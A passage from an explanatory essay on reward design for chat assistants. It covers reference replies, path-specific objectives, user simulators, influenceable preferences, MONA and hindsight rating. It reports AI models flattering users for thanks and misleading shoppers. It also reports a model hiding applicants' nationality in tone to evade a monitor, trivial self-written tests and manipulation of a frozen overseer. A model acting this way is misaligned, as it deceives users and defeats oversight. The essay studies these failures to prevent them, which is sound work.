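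But the judge in that comparison didn't see the complaint. When a judge did receive the complaint, along with how to fix the planted error, its verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error closely matched human annotators' verdicts (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Checking a specific claim seems much easier than finding the error unaided. This favours showing the judge the user's corrections as claims to check, with their tone removed. The result doesn't show how well a judge would reject false complaints, because all the planted ones were true. With complaints from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24.

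Some claims can be checked outside the transcript. The developer can run the program that supposedly fails on line 12, or look in the database to see whether the agent cancelled the flights. Where no such test exists, Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only if the user could check the result.

By that rule, the judge should accept the tenant's report of a burn by the window and may mark down the first answer for not asking about damage, but "I knew it" should not affect its assessment of the legal question. Many replies fall between these cases. When a user complains that the advice was unhelpful, for example, they are well placed to know, but the assistant's manner may have affected what they wrote. For these replies, a developer can also try replacing the reaction with one that the assistant did not influence.

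## Scoring against a reply the assistant did not influence

Without the remark about scheming landlords, the tenant might still have thanked the assistant, or might have asked another question. A judge who saw that reply instead of the real one would give the remark no credit for the gratitude it caused. The theory behind this remedy comes from work on artificial agents in general. Applying it to conversation is difficult because someone has to predict what the tenant would have written without the assistant's influence and decide which kinds of influence to remove.

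### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. Few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its software should promote, yet software that can increase its reward by changing beliefs could do a lot of harm. They propose writing no reward for beliefs and removing the agent's incentive to control them.

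The designer chooses a delicate variable Z, a baseline action ā, and the paths in the causal diagram along which the action's effects will count. If every path except those through Z counts, the objective for an action a is

U(a, Z_ā)

The training objective is the utility when the agent takes action a but Z has the value it would have had after ā. Everything else still responds to a. The test for an instrumental control incentive makes the same substitution, but only to detect the incentive. Because Z no longer depends on a, no path runs from the action through Z to the utility, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

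In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point, because the ice-cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Suppose instead that the designer treats the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path" when calculating the reward. In that calculation the short way stays blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the person and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent responds to the change, starting from the new situation and taking the short way.

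A penalty for barging would also work in such a small world. The path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody can write the right penalty.

The agent may still change the delicate variable as a side effect, so the method is safe only if that variable is also stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do it much harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on the toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with users' interests as the delicate variable. Their objective slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift built into the simulation remained, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

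### Building a reference reply

For a chat assistant, the action is the message m₁ and the delicate variable is the user state, or part of it. A developer could apply the method in four steps:

1. Choose a baseline message, such as a plain statement of the rule on wear and damage.
2. Estimate the state the baseline message would leave the user in.
3. Have a user simulator in that state write a reply to the assistant's actual message.
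4. Show the judge the actual message followed by this reference reply.

The live conversation continues with the real reply, since the tenant is waiting for an answer. Only the scoring uses the reference.

In the earlier example, the flattering message could outscore the honest one because it raised the chance of thanks from 0.5 to 0.9. If the reference user gives thanks with probability 0.5 after either message, the expected scores are 0.8 + 0.5w for the honest message and 0.6 + 0.5w for the flattering one. The honest message leads by 0.2 whatever the reaction weight w. Counting more reactions adds the same amount to both scores, so a lasting good mood no longer favors the flattering message.

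If thanks are equally likely after every message, they don't help the judge decide which message is better. Hiding them from the judge would have the same effect with much less work. A reference reply is worth generating only if it still responds to what the message contains. A programmer in a neutral mood would still notice that the program fails on line 12, and a calm tenant who is asked about damage would still mention the burn by the window. So the developer should keep the simulated user's mood and trust at the baseline but let the user read the message, test the program and answer questions.

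That line is hard to draw. A tenant who already distrusted the landlord would welcome the remark without any change of mood. Using the reference reply removes thanks that come from a changed state, but keeps thanks for confirming what the user already believed. Suppose the reference user gives thanks after 60% of flattering messages and 50% of honest ones. The flattering message in the example would then score higher than the honest one only if w, the judge's weight on thanks, were above 0.2/0.1 = 2, which no sensible judge would have. But a little warmth that lowers quality by only 0.01 and has the same effect on thanks would raise the reward once w exceeds 0.1.

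The first message can still affect the reward through the tenant's next request, because the real tenant still asks for the stern letter. To prevent this, the developer has to either continue the conversation from the reference reply and score that branch, or give the first message no credit for later messages.

Developers also can't collect true reference replies by experiment. They can observe tenants who read the remark and tenants who read the plain statement, but not a tenant who read the remark while staying in the mood the plain statement would have produced. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments generally cannot identify such effects once they extend beyond a single step, though a simulation can compute them under further assumptions. The method therefore depends on the quality of the simulated user.

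### How well models simulate users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between simulated users and people. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same customer-service agent. The study compares users on an index from 0 to 100 that combines how they write, share information, ask for clarification, react when things go wrong and rate the agent, and how often the agent succeeds. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

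The simulators were weakest at the things that matter most for reactions. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People wrote things like "This is ridiculous", whereas simulated customers tended to change course quietly. The simulators also rated the agent more favourably than people did. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and a prompt based on the study's findings lowered one model's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

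Excess politeness by itself would do little harm to a reference reply. If the simulator thanks the assistant with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 after every message, the honest message still leads by 0.2. The harmful errors vary with the message, and an average realism score doesn't reveal them. One example is a simulator that is too easily pleased by compliments.

By October 2026 simulators had become much better at sounding like people. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 against a classifier that learns to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones. They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of what the user was supposed to want and passed a test of naturalness. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with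 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong general model, passed the naturalness test only 10.2% of the time. When UserLM-2.0 had seven separate requirements to convey, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid.

The classifier was trained only on the user's messages, because the assistants' differing styles would have revealed which conversations were simulated. It could therefore check whether "Thanks, that's really helpful" sounded like a real user, but not whether a real user would have written it after that particular answer, which is what a reference reply depends on.

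Research on persuasion comes closer to testing it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people and simulated users reported how strongly they held a belief after each message from a persuader. Ordinary language models playing users were too easy to persuade. On average, their beliefs shifted more when the persuader only repeated its position than when GPT-5 argued for it. In one case, the belief was near 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 after GPT-5's arguments, but 0.92 after repetition alone.

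Moore and colleagues then built a simulator with an explicit record of the user's beliefs. It breaks each message into separate claims, updates the probabilities of several linked beliefs, then has a language model write the reply. A language-model judge gave the simulator 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the ordinary simulator. This design suits reference replies, because a developer could skip the update and have the simulator reply from the old beliefs. But it doesn't model trust between the speakers, and each topic needs its own network of beliefs. It also barely beat the ordinary simulator at predicting how specific people's beliefs would change, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145, so its reply could sound human without matching what this tenant would have written.

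Instead of building a simulator, a developer might ask a model to edit the real reply, removing whatever the assistant's influence had added. The model would have to judge how much that influence had changed the reply. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models whether an argument would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion online. The models' answers agreed only slightly with the posters' own records of which replies had changed their minds (kappa between 0.079 and 0.178). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signals of credibility. A model with these faults would underestimate the effect of the appeal to grievance, so it could leave much of the tenant's gratitude in the edited reply.

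### Choosing a baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three kinds of baseline. The simplest fixes the delicate variable at its current value, here the tenant's mood before the assistant answers. The second applies a rule for how the variable usually changes, such as that people calm down as a conversation goes on. The third, which they consider the most principled, predicts what would have happened under a trusted default policy, such as an assistant that states the law plainly. The baseline must not depend on the message the developer is scoring, or the incentive returns.

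These choices matter most when the purpose of the conversation is to change the user. If a student asks why ice floats and a simulator holds the student's understanding at its starting point, the reference student will be as confused after a good lesson as after a bad one. Similarly, if the simulator holds mood fixed, a grieving person who wants comfort will look as distressed after a kind message as after a cold one. The developer could let understanding change and hold only trust and mood fixed, which would help with the lesson but not with the grief. Using a trusted tutor or counsellor as the baseline would set a sensible standard, but the assistant would get no extra reward for leaving the user better off than the baseline does.

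### Which changes of mind are legitimate

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem in a general model. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgment. The AI's actions can change both the world and θ:

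(s, θ) → action a → (s′, θ′)

The same event can therefore be good by the standards of one θ and bad by those of another, and nothing in the model determines which standards should count.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially never wants to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions at the time will convert him. Bob's original and converted selves disagree about the best policy, and the scores give no reason to favour the original. The same scores could describe a student who hates the first lesson and later values the subject.

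Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Definition | Whose standards count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, and can still cause harmful ones |
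| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and can still permit harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Permits influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
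| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and following it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | All the states the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Three of the definitions fail on a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the case, a man named Derek wants above all to become a poet, but he will hate it if he does. Judged by his initial standards, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is. Using his natural development as the standard leads to the same result, because he would go on wanting to be a poet without the assistant. A privileged standard does too, if the designer picks Derek's original ambition. Judging by standards that the assistant did not influence therefore doesn't guarantee that its influence is good.

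Clickbait shows the weakness of the myopic definition. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, and a system that optimizes for only one step does not account for that loss.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because each version of him objects to what the other wants.

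Standard training on ratings of finished answers resembles the final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A fixed judge who applies only written standards resembles the privileged reward. If the judge also counts thanks, the score includes some of the user's real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues class path-specific objectives with the natural shifts reward, so scoring against a reference reply has the weaknesses of that definition. It would stop an assistant from earning reward by converting Bob to belief in the conspiracy, but if Bob already believed in it, he would thank the assistant in his reference reply for agreeing with him.

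The paper doesn't conclude that developers should give up. People often help friends through changes of mind without a theory of which version of the person counts, and an assistant might learn acceptable compromises too. The paper's test of whether every version of the person would approve is also useful in ordinary cases. The tenant before and after the conversation would probably both welcome learning the rule on wear and tear, so a developer could let that change count. The tenant might endorse the new suspicion of the landlord only after acquiring it, which is a reason to hold it fixed. But somebody still has to estimate what each version would say, which brings back the problem of simulation.

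### Withholding credit for later effects

A simpler remedy is to leave the reaction alone and limit how far back its credit travels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on its own reward, with nothing for what happens afterwards. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the step is likely to be later:

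reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The overseer must predict how useful a step will be without seeing its consequences. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has a control incentive over the state, reward and approval of the current step only, while ordinary training also gives it a control incentive over every later step.

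The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In one, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described identical finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide on the loan. Changing only the nationality made its decisions much worse. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its decisions.

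In the other task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

In the loan task, as in flattery, the first step does little for its own score but sets up a gain for the second. In a conversation, MONA would give an opening compliment no credit for the four grateful replies after the first, or for an easier request. If each message's reward includes the user's immediate reaction, the threshold for outright flattery returns to 0.5, but a little extra warmth can still produce a net gain in reward at a much lower weight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy within a single response.

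The approval score also counters the passivity that Wu and colleagues attribute to one-turn rewards. An overseer can approve of asking the tenant about damage because the answer will probably matter, without waiting to see whether the tenant is irritated. The approval need not be very accurate. When the researchers added noise to it in a small grid world, agents still did the task properly with quite noisy approval, provided the training horizon suited the noise. However, the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor by other means.

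One of their experiments replaced the overseer's prediction with a simulation, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the result became the approval score. The cheating came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Reference replies have the same weakness if the user simulator that writes them reads the assistant's message. Even if the developer holds the recorded mood fixed, the policy may find phrasings that make the simulator write a grateful reply.

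### Judging once the outcome is known

The opposite approach is to delay the rating until the outcome is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are predicting how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence that prediction. In their method, a simulated user talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the user needed, and only then does the evaluator rate the assistant. The outcome depends on the product's actual features, so falsely claiming that the television is 8K may persuade the user to buy it but doesn't change the resolution the user gets in the simulation.

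Liang and colleagues measured users' true benefit separately from their satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something unsuitable scored −1, and buying something suitable scored up to 1, depending on the price. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true benefit fell below zero. When they trained it with simulated hindsight instead, both rose.

They also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who shopped with one version or the other, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

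| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before shoppers knew the outcome, they liked the two assistants almost equally, so a judge reading their reactions at that point could hardly have told which one was misleading them. The habit of misleading people also carried over slightly to other subjects. On a sycophancy benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the hindsight version scored 0.667.

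Shopping suits this method unusually well because each product either has the feature or lacks it, and the result is known immediately. In the tenant's case, the simulation would need information about the local law, the condition of the carpet and how a tribunal would rule. With that information, the developer could check the assistant's answer directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object that hindsight rewards an agent for steering events as well as for giving good advice, so it restores an incentive that MONA removes. The shopping study shows one way this could happen. Participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so an assistant that talked them out of buying would not have its rating lowered by a disappointing purchase. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a model under a different kind of pressure learned to do much the same.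 The true-benefit score has a similar gap, since it penalizes a bad purchase but not a needless refusal to buy. Measuring what the user missed by not buying would partly close this gap.

Hindsight also corrects only mistaken expectations. The shopper still wants an 8K television after learning that the assistant lied, and so gives it a bad rating. Bob's preferences have changed, so even if he rated the system after a year of conspiracy videos, knowing every consequence, he would rate it highly because he would believe the videos had shown him the truth.
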